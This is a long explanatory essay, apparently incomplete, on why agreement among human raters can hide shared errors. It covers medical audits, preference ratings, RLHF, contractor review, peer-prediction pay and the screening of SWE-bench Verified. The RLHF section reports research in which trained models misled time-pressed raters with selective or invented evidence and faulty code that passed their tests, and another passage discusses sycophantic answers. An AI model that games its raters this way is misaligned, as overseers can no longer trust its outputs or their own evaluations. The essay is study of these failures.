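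Replacing a few unusual physicians would barely reduce disagreement, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and most of the variation came from how they judged particular cases. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but did not rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. Auditors can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving experts all the relevant context, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

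Expert audits can still produce useful estimates if the auditor also measures the experts' own errors. Let r be the share of labels to which experts object, m the share of wrong labels they miss, and f the share of right labels to which they wrongly object. Rearranging the earlier formula for reported errors gives the true error rate:

p = (r − f)/(1 − m − f).

Suppose experts object to 15% of a random sample of unanimously passed answers and miss 30% of errors. The true error rate is about 15% if they object to 5% of correct answers, and about 8% if they object to 10%. If they object to 15% of correct answers, the audit provides no evidence of shared errors. Cecil and Freedman's experts judged only 35 sections that neither a first rater nor GPT-5 had questioned, and all 35 came from answers in which the chatbot had been told to insert an error. The study therefore gives no estimate of f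 for ordinary material.

To estimate m and f, the auditor can add answers to the sample that published evidence shows to be right or wrong. Experts should cite evidence when they object, so a third person can check whether the source supports the objection. This works well for questions about a drug dose or the site of a disease. Where informed doctors would still disagree, the auditor can report how often experts dispute the raters' labels and how often they dispute one another's, but can't convert either figure into an error rate.

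## Preference ratings of chatbot answers: biases that raters share

AI companies also ask raters which of two chatbot answers is better, a question that may have no right answer. Raters often disagree about this, so unanimous mistakes are a smaller worry than a bias that most raters share, such as a slight preference for long or confident answers.

### From a comparison to a training signal

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then chooses the better one or scores each, for example from 1 to 5. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type their own prompts, see answers from two models and say which they prefer. When several raters judge the same answers, developers commonly keep the majority choice or the average score.

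Developers can use the results to test a model, scoring it by the share of comparisons it wins. They can also use them as training data, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. A developer collects human ratings, trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers earn high predicted ratings. The reward model replaces human raters because paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much. Because it learns to imitate the raters, it also learns any bias they share, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that fit that bias.

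### Weak agreement can hide a common lean

Raters in published studies usually fall well short of full agreement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers mark errors in chatbot answers. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.94 for refusals to answer but only 0.64 for factual errors. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.63 between people's verdicts on the same computer programs, although each program either worked or didn't. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists kappas from 0.09 to 0.94 across many kinds of public data sets.

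Raters can share a strong bias even when their agreement is low. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each rater independently has a 65% chance of choosing the longer one. Two raters then make the same choice 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), and kappa is zero, because chance agreement is also 54.5%. An agreement report would not show the shared preference for longer answers, yet adding raters would make the majority more likely to choose the longer one.

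| Raters per comparison | Chance that the majority chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 11 | 85% |
| 101 | 99.9% |

### Confident wording that hides errors

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording makes errors harder to notice. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. Across these tests and similar ones of simple and complex language, the crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 examples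 for each type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, though part of this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

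These results depend on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment, the researchers checked attention by including some answers to the wrong prompt, and crowdworkers scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. A company that tested its raters only with such obvious errors would therefore have found no problem with them.

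Crowdworkers also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong prompt does not make a statement less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each type of error. Asking raters to mark specific errors instead of giving an overall preference may therefore leave some of the bias in place.

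### Training a chatbot to win approval

Wen and colleagues studied the effect of training a model on such approval. They used one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and had people judge the output before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, after reading the model's choice and its argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The reference labels for the passages came from people who had worked without a time limit, and those for the programs came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

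| Task and source of the training signal | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, earlier judgements of the same task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated raters | 31.3%, then 45.7% | Up 18.3 percentage points |

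After the models were trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but it was barely more likely to be correct. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the raters' tests. Paying raters more for correct judgements, such as $3 instead of $1.50 for a verdict on a passage, did not prevent this.

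An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options, so adding raters might not help. If raters had the same 65.1% chance of approving each wrong answer, a majority of 11 raters would approve about 85% of the wrong answers. The true figure would depend on how that chance varied between answers, since some probably fooled almost everyone and others only a few.

The time limit probably explains much of the failure. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues imitated human approval of programs by rewarding those that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. Giving raters more time to check would be more promising than adding more hurried raters.

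### Newer evidence on length, flattery and confidence

The models in both experiments are now old and weak, so the experiments' percentages don't describe current chatbots. Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm some shared biases, but with differing estimates of their strength.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that a rule preferring the longer answer matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. That margin of seven or eight percentage points over a coin toss could decide a test. If two models were equally good and raters chose the longer answer 57.1% of the time, a model that always wrote more would win about 571 of 1,000 comparisons. Chance alone would rarely take it above 531.

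Some of the preference for longer answers may be justified, because they can contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that balancing answer lengths in the training data made reward models worse at predicting human preferences, and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a weak relationship between an answer's length and its chance of being chosen.

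The evidence on flattery is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers raised participants' ratings of quality by 0.375 points, with a standard error of 0.093. Participants also trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. They became more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the damage. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose sycophantic answers only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time.

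Both results could be true if flattery mostly sways the person being flattered. A rater who judges an answer to someone else's question has less reason to enjoy the compliment. If so, auditing for flattery would matter more for ratings from a chatbot's own users than for ratings from hired reviewers.

The evidence on confident wording is older. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a review of what human ratings reward, still relies on Hosking and colleagues for the finding that assertive answers seem more factual than they are. A company that wants to know whether its current raters have this weakness should test them.

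### What ten raters are worth

Adding raters helps less when their errors are correlated and so tend to fall on the same items. Suppose that k raters each have errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The average of n independent raters has error variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

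n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Raters | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, three raters provide more than half the information that an unlimited number could. The same formula applies to language models used as raters, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025).

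An auditor needs reference labels to calculate r, because r describes the raters' errors, not their verdicts. The 0.63 from Wen and colleagues is a correlation between verdicts, so it would be the wrong value for r in the formula.

The formula also leaves out any bias that raters share on average. Suppose that every rater scores confident answers 0.4 points too high, and write the score for one such answer as

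score = true quality + 0.4 + the rater's own error.

Averaging over many raters shrinks the last term but leaves the 0.4 unchanged, so the average rating from a million raters would still be 0.4 points too high. Among confident answers, r could even be zero, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their average, and the 0.4 is that average.

Rating more answers doesn't remove the bias either, because a preference for confident answers favours the more confident model on every prompt. If raters all misunderstand one obscure prompt, the error matters less in a test with thousands of prompts, since other misunderstandings may favour the other model.

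To measure such a bias, a company can use the method of Hosking and colleagues and give raters pairs of answers that contain the same facts but differ in tone or length. If each rater sees only one version from each pair and raters mark fewer errors in the confident versions, the difference is due to tone. To measure overall preference, raters can compare the two versions directly. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 57% preference for one style would be unlikely if raters had no preference overall. A preference for the longer version is clearly a bias only if the extra words add nothing useful.

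### The proposal to use more than ten raters

Google Research has nevertheless recommended more raters. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) argues that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often require more than ten. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the simulation behind this advice, which Google Research ran with two researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology.

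The simulation compares two models, A and B, on items such as chatbot conversations that people rate for safety. For each item, it sets a probability for every possible label, using patterns from real data sets. It then draws the human ratings and model A's labels from those probabilities. Model B's labels come from the same probabilities mixed with random noise, so A is better by design. The researchers divided totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings between items and raters in different ways, and recorded which divisions reliably revealed A's advantage.

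The best division depended on the method used to score the models. One method checks whether a model's most common label matches the human majority. Another, called total variation, compares the whole spread of labels, for example whether 55% or 90% of people call a comment toxic. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect a statistically significant difference, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

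| Material | Matching the majority label | Matching the whole spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater per item | 500 ratings, 80 raters per item |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters per item |

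The recommendation of more than ten raters per item applies when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. For majority labels, extra raters usually wasted the budget, although one set of tweets with 12 categories was an exception. In runs with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rater per item, 65% with ten and 41% with 100. Korn and Welty also say that adding items helps more than adding raters when the goal is to match the majority.

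If N items each have K raters, and errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average error is v(1 + (K − 1)r)/(NK), where v is the variance of a single rating's error and r is the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item. When the budget fixes NK, using one rater per item gives the lowest variance for any positive r. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found, in real ratings, that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

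Later work supports using many raters when the spread of ratings matters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for each rater's habits across items, which raises the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for the chatbot safety data. But with 80 raters per conversation, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations, far too few to represent what people ask a chatbot.

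None of these numbers shows how many raters would overcome a shared bias. In the simulation by Pandita and colleagues, the ideal model labels items as people do, including their mistakes. If 65% of people would accept a confident wrong answer, a model that accepts it 65% of the time is perfect by this standard, and adding raters only measures the 65% more precisely. The simulation tests whether a second team would reach the same conclusion about A and B, and a second team with the same bias would. That is acceptable when the aim is to learn what people find offensive, because the test is then meant to measure their opinions, but it is a serious limitation when the answers are true or false.

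### When unanimity should lower confidence

Raters may share a bias even when they disagree, but very strong agreement can also be a warning. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that when a shared failure is possible, additional agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be true. One example is a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a group of six.

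Using earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, and n witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is G/(G + I), where

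G = 0.99 × 0.52^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n

I = 0.99 × 0.133^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n.

| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Probability of guilt if bias is impossible | Probability of guilt with a 1% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 59% |

Ten witnesses who all identify the suspect are less convincing than one, because fair line-ups almost never produce ten matching identifications. Even when the suspect is guilty, all ten would agree in about one in 700 fair line-ups (0.52^10), compared with about one in three biased ones (0.9^10). Ten matching identifications therefore probably come from a biased line-up, and so aren't evidence of guilt. If the line-up has a 1% chance of being biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

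The 1% and 90% figures are assumptions, as is the idea that a biased line-up affects all witnesses equally. Gunn and colleagues note that real biases vary in strength, and that the result depends heavily on how they vary.

The effect is much weaker for raters who normally recognise a correct answer. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and that each rater accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, except for the 2% of answers, right or wrong, that are so persuasive that each rater accepts them 95% of the time. If three raters all accept an answer, the probability that it is correct is 94%. With six raters, this probability peaks at 97%, and with 20 it falls to 95%. Without the persuasive answers, it would be 99.9% with six raters. In this example, the shared bias mainly limits how confident we can be in an answer that every rater accepts, because careful raters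 would often agree on a correct answer anyway.

When raters are unanimous, an auditor should therefore consider how often they usually agree on that kind of question. Ten raters agreeing that a chatbot refused to answer is unremarkable. If ten raters all prefer the same answer on a topic where they usually split six to four, that answer may be far better, or they may all be responding to its length or tone. Someone with access to the facts can distinguish these explanations by checking the answers more slowly.

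## Contract raters for AI companies: audits, incentives and the use of AI tools

AI companies buy many of their ratings from firms, such as Scale AI and Mercor, that recruit and manage contractors. These firms need to know whether the ratings are accurate, and now also whether a person produced them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), Scale began with contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually recruited better-paid people with doctorates and other advanced degrees. Some of the work needs no advanced degree. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who works through Outlier, an online platform, usually for $17 to $20 an hour. She works in half-hour blocks, reading real, anonymised conversations with chatbots and rating the answers against a rubric.

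### Layers of review

In 2025, Scale AI described how it checks answers to questions that require a doctorate. One expert solves the problem, and a second solves it without seeing the first answer. If their answers differ, they discuss the problem until they agree. Another person then makes a final check. Only this check can catch an error that both experts made, and it can do so reliably only if the checker works through the problem again.

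Scale also built an automated check for errors that get through these rounds. Two language models solve the problem separately, then debate if they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, and a third model gives a verdict. Scale reports that this system caught 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced data set, compared with 23% for a single model. The labels for Scale's own test questions came from its final round of human review, so a model would have been marked wrong for finding an error that the reviewers had missed.

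The debating models also wrongly flagged a larger share of correct answers than single models did, by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests. If 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong and these rates apply, the debate catches about 53 more errors than a single model but also flags about 264 more correct answers. Someone then has to recheck about five correct answers for each additional error found. Scale considers this worthwhile, and for expensive expert data it may be.

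When Scale added the system to its production work, the share of answers that final human reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. The system probably removed many errors, but reviewers who know that an answer has passed an automated check may also read it less carefully and so flag fewer errors. To rule this out, Scale could give reviewers a random mix of checked and unchecked answers without telling them which are which.

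### Audits by the customer

An AI company can also check the labels it buys. Scale AI's technical documentation describes how customers can audit labels on images and on lidar scans, which measure distances with laser light. The customer's auditor accepts or rejects a finished task and lists any errors by type and severity. If a box drawn around an object is less than 30 centimetres out of place, for example, the error is mild and does not lower the quality score. Scale can dispute an error, the customer can escalate the dispute, and a further review can find that the customer was wrong.

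This process keeps mistaken objections from making good work look bad. It protects less against an inattentive auditor, because the auditor can see the rater's labels during the check and an audit that lists no errors is taken to mean there are none.

Ratings of chatbot answers have no fixed standard like the 30-centimetre limit, so the customer has to decide what counts as an error before auditing them. One example is approving an answer that contains a false statement. When raters simply choose which of two acceptable answers they prefer, the auditor can measure only disagreement.

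### Ratings outside a contractor's field

Extra layers of review help little if none of the reviewers know the subject. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who rated Google's Gemini chatbot through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Under the old guidelines, they were supposed to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they reportedly had to keep such prompts, rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent.

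Google replied that raters also judge style and format. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording should not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

That defence is reasonable for formatting but weaker for accuracy, since the medical answers discussed earlier show that several non-specialists can approve the same false statement. The rule does little harm if Google's staff leave ratings with these notes out of accuracy scores, but averaging them with the others would hide the missing expertise. Specialists could measure the effect by rating a random sample of the answers that carry such notes.

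It is unclear whether Google later restored the option to skip. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, summarizes a WIRED report on the dismissal of raters and says Google has reportedly been developing an AI model to rate answers.

### Contractors removed for using AI

Some contractors already leave the rating to AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said colleagues used it "all the time". Another admitted using it and showed what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

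Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* points out that the article carries no detailed reply from OpenAI.

The documents also describe a second layer of contractors who review the first layer's work and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion. Under the guidelines, these reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also may not use AI detection software, which the guidelines call unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell the first-layer contractors why they suspect AI use, because those contractors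 could then hide the signs.

The advice about patterns is sensible because most contractors may be innocent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers suspect 80% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900. They will suspect 80 people who used AI and 90 who did not. Keeping the reasons for suspicion secret protects the detection method but makes it harder for those 90 to defend themselves.

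### How common the practice is

We cannot tell from Cox's interviews what share of contractors use AI. Researchers have estimated it among people who answer online surveys, who do similar piecework but usually have less to lose. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes, pasting and other behaviour while 250 people completed a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Under 10% of participants recruited through Prolific showed signs of having written at least one free-text answer with AI, compared with over 80% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used AI. Earlier estimates they cite range from about 21% to 46%.

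Every participant on both platforms had an approval rate above 98%, meaning that previous clients had accepted nearly all of their work. Yet a high approval rate evidently did not ensure that workers on Mechanical Turk wrote their own answers. Clients may have approved AI-written work without noticing, or the workers may have earned their records before they started using AI. Either way, a client who did fewer checks because of the approval rate would have made a serious mistake.

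Measures to prevent AI use had limited success. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that anyone had. Even if their method catches every case, finding none among 50 people shows only that the true rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they attributed to AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed AI-written answers. The 44 most often cited an AI-like style and unusually fast completion (28 each), and 14 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar.

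Most of these signs are in the text, so they are absent when a contractor only clicks on the better of two answers. The other main clue is a fast response, which a contractor can hide by waiting a minute before clicking.

### Why copied ratings look reliable

When raters consult the same AI tool, they share its mistakes. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers. Careful raters and the tool are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are all independent. Raters who copy the tool are then as accurate as careful raters, but they agree with each other much more often.

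| How the rater chooses | Right choices | Agreement with a careful rater | Agreement with a rater who copies the tool | Average agreement if 30% of colleagues copy the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 80% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Copies the tool | 80% | 68% | 100% | 78% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the answer that seems worse | 20% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The last two rows describe real behaviour. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, and wondered how much difference this made among hundreds of other raters. An agreement report would expose this person fairly quickly. But it would also rank raters who copy the tool above careful ones, so a manager who removed raters with low agreement would favour those who copy.

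Copying also removes the benefit of extra raters. A majority of three careful raters would be right about 90% of the time, but three raters who copy the same tool are right 80% of the time, the same as one rater.

### When raters see a model's suggestion

AI can influence even raters who follow the rules, because some projects show them a model's suggested labels. The Census Bureau's sighted checkers tended to accept the code in front of them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested whether crowdworkers also tend to accept a model's labels.

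One study used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Crowdworkers chose from 20 labels for themes such as mistrust or the influence of family, and five people labeled each excerpt. One group worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list, as a list identified as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. In total, 410 people took part, including those in repetitions with a second model and a second set of conversations.

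| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by all five | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's score against the people's majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score in the last row runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds labels that people did not choose or omits labels they chose. The 0.79 comes from the group that saw a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in people's labels.

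People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their work but took longer, possibly because they were also asked about the quality of the suggestions. They accepted most of the suggested labels even though they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

The suggestions could also have changed a conclusion about the community. The majority labelled 19 excerpts as showing that someone based vaccine decisions on data when they had the suggestions, compared with only four without them.

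These excerpts often had no single right answer, so the study doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. Some people may have accepted a valid label they would otherwise have overlooked. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would not make agreement a reliable measure of label quality, because when several raters see the same suggestion, their agreement partly reflects how persuasive the suggestion is.

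Schroeder and colleagues mixed test questions into the work, using excerpts on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial. Participants failed 11.6% of these questions, and the rate did not change significantly when they saw suggestions. The questions could identify participants who misunderstood the task, but were poorly suited to detecting whether suggestions influenced answers on difficult excerpts.

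Giving each rater a different model would not guarantee independent errors either. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's and 0.44 against those of unaided people. The two models' labels were more similar to each other than either model's were to the people's.

AI help may be more useful where answers are clearly right or wrong. Scale gave experts live feedback on their solutions, with hints that did not state the answer. Only 15% of contributors engaged with the feedback, but Scale says 87% of those who did changed a wrong answer to a right one. It does not report how many changed a right answer to a wrong one.

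A firm can give raters AI suggestions and still measure fairly if it records each rater's answer before showing the suggestion. If that takes too long, it can withhold suggestions on a random part of the work and use only that part to score the model and calculate agreement.

### Pay that depends on agreement

Companies can pay contractors more when their labels match their colleagues', an approach called peer prediction that needs no reference labels. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) examines its main weakness, which is that raters can match one another without doing the work.

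The main example is students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, while noticing its length or spelling mistakes takes almost none. If all the students grade by length, their grades will agree. They don't have to conspire to do this, because the length is obvious to all of them.

Suppose contractors earn $1 each time they match a colleague's choice between two chatbot answers. Careful judgement takes effort worth 10 cents and is right 80% of the time, as before. The longer answer is better half of the time. The table shows a contractor's average earnings per comparison, minus the cost of effort.

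| This contractor | Colleagues judge carefully | Colleagues choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 58 cents | 40 cents |
| Chooses the longer answer | 50 cents | $1 |

It pays each contractor to do what the others do, whether that is being careful or choosing the longer answer. Both situations are equilibria, meaning that no one can gain by changing alone, but all the contractors earn more when everyone chooses the longer answer.

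Some of these schemes deter the simplest form of laziness by paying only for agreement above the level expected from the raters' answers to other items. This excess is raw agreement minus chance agreement, the numerator of Cohen's kappa. If all raters always pick the first answer, they match every time, but their expected chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

Contractors can still defeat this scheme by choosing the longer answer. If the longer answer comes first half of the time, chance agreement is 50%. Contractors who follow length match every time and earn 50 cents, while careful ones earn 18 cents for effort worth 10 cents to them. Gao and colleagues prove that under any scheme that relies only on raters' reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, there can be situations in which everyone is better off following an easy cue. Their proof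 considers a cue that produces exactly the same pattern of reports as careful work, so the scheme has to pay the same for both, and following the cue saves the effort.

### Spot checks against trusted labels

Gao and colleagues propose comparing a random share of each rater's work with labels from someone trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Colleagues' answers then have no effect on pay. Let c be the cost of careful work on one item, B the bonus for matching a trusted label, a the chance that careful work matches it, and b the chance that the best cheap cue does. Careful work pays if the share of items checked is at least

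p = c/(B(a − b)).

In the example, if the trusted labels are always right, a $1 bonus requires checking a third of the comparisons (0.10/0.30), while a $5 bonus requires checking one in 15.

Gao and colleagues prove that also paying for agreement on the unchecked items increases the number of checks needed, for all the schemes of this general type that they knew of. Paying for agreement rewards contractors who all take the same shortcut, and the spot checks first have to cancel that reward. With a $1 bonus, the combined scheme in the example would have to check at least 68% of comparisons before contractors earned more by all being careful than by all choosing the longer answer.

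The result assumes that raters care only about their average earnings and effort, and that they use the same strategy on every item. Trusted labels can contain random errors but must not be biased. If the experts who provide them also favour longer answers, the checks will reward that bias. The result also assumes that the employer wants to minimise checks and doesn't mind how much it pays in rewards, which suits grades or points better than wages. A rating firm would have to include the bonuses in its costs, and contractors may dislike income that depends on a few large, random payments.

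Perhaps the best reply from designers is a hierarchical scheme that de Alfaro and others proposed in 2015. Experts check only the top layer of raters, which gives those raters a reason to be careful. Each lower layer is paid for matching the one above, so careful work is the only equilibrium, and a few trusted labels can support a large group. Gao and colleagues accept this argument but note that all raters must know their layer, so the scheme treats people differently. The scheme is practical for rating firms because they already have reviewers above other contractors. Lower layers would still learn to repeat any common error in the layers above.

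Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which participants coordinated on uninformative answers. They also found in an earlier study that their own preferred method worked well over three years in a large university class.

AI tools make the incentive problem harder because they let raters get an answer that is often right with little effort. If a tool matches the trusted label 75% of the time and careful work matches it 80% of the time, the company must check 40% of comparisons, instead of one in 15, for the $5 bonus to make careful work worthwhile for the rater. If the tool is as accurate as a careful person, no amount of random checking is enough. Gao and colleagues observe that an employer would not want raters to make the effort if an effortless cue were perfect. But a company that already has the tool's labels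 is paying contractors for a second set with different errors.

A firm can restore the incentive to rate carefully by choosing seeded items on which common AI tools are right only half the time but careful people are still right 80% of the time. Copying a tool then earns no more than choosing the longer answer, and checking one comparison in 15 is enough again. The firm would have to replace these items as tools improve, and would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate in ordinary work.

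## A coding benchmark that people had checked: SWE-bench Verified

AI companies compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks graded by computer, but people have checked whether the tasks are fair. For a version called SWE-bench Verified, three developers examined each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove the task. A later audit still found flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks in this version.

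Each task comes from a reported fault that developers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix. It must write a code change, called a patch, that removes the fault. The patch must pass hidden tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

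The tests serve as the reference label, but they can be wrong. They come from the change that originally fixed the bug, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them. A patch that does not work may also pass.

### How developers screened the tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then judged each task separately, rating from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how serious the risk was that the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed.

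OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, with nobody adjudicating conflicts, so a single developer could remove a task. OpenAI acknowledged that this rule would discard some good tasks, but wanted more confidence in those that remained. At least one developer objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the issue in 38.3%. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks in all, leaving roughly 540, from which OpenAI chose the final 500.

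The announcement gives no agreement rate, but a minimum can be calculated from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reuses the ratings to test an automated checker. The paper keeps only the tasks on which all three developers agreed, then removes some apparent mistakes. This leaves 1,076 tasks for the clarity of the issue and 833 for the quality of the tests. The developers therefore agreed about the tests in at least 49% of the 1,699 tasks, and possibly in many more.

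The checkers agreed completely that none of the final 500 tasks had a serious flaw, because a single objection would have removed a task. So all of a task's checkers had missed any serious flaw that remained in it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was once confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one.

### The audit of 138 tasks

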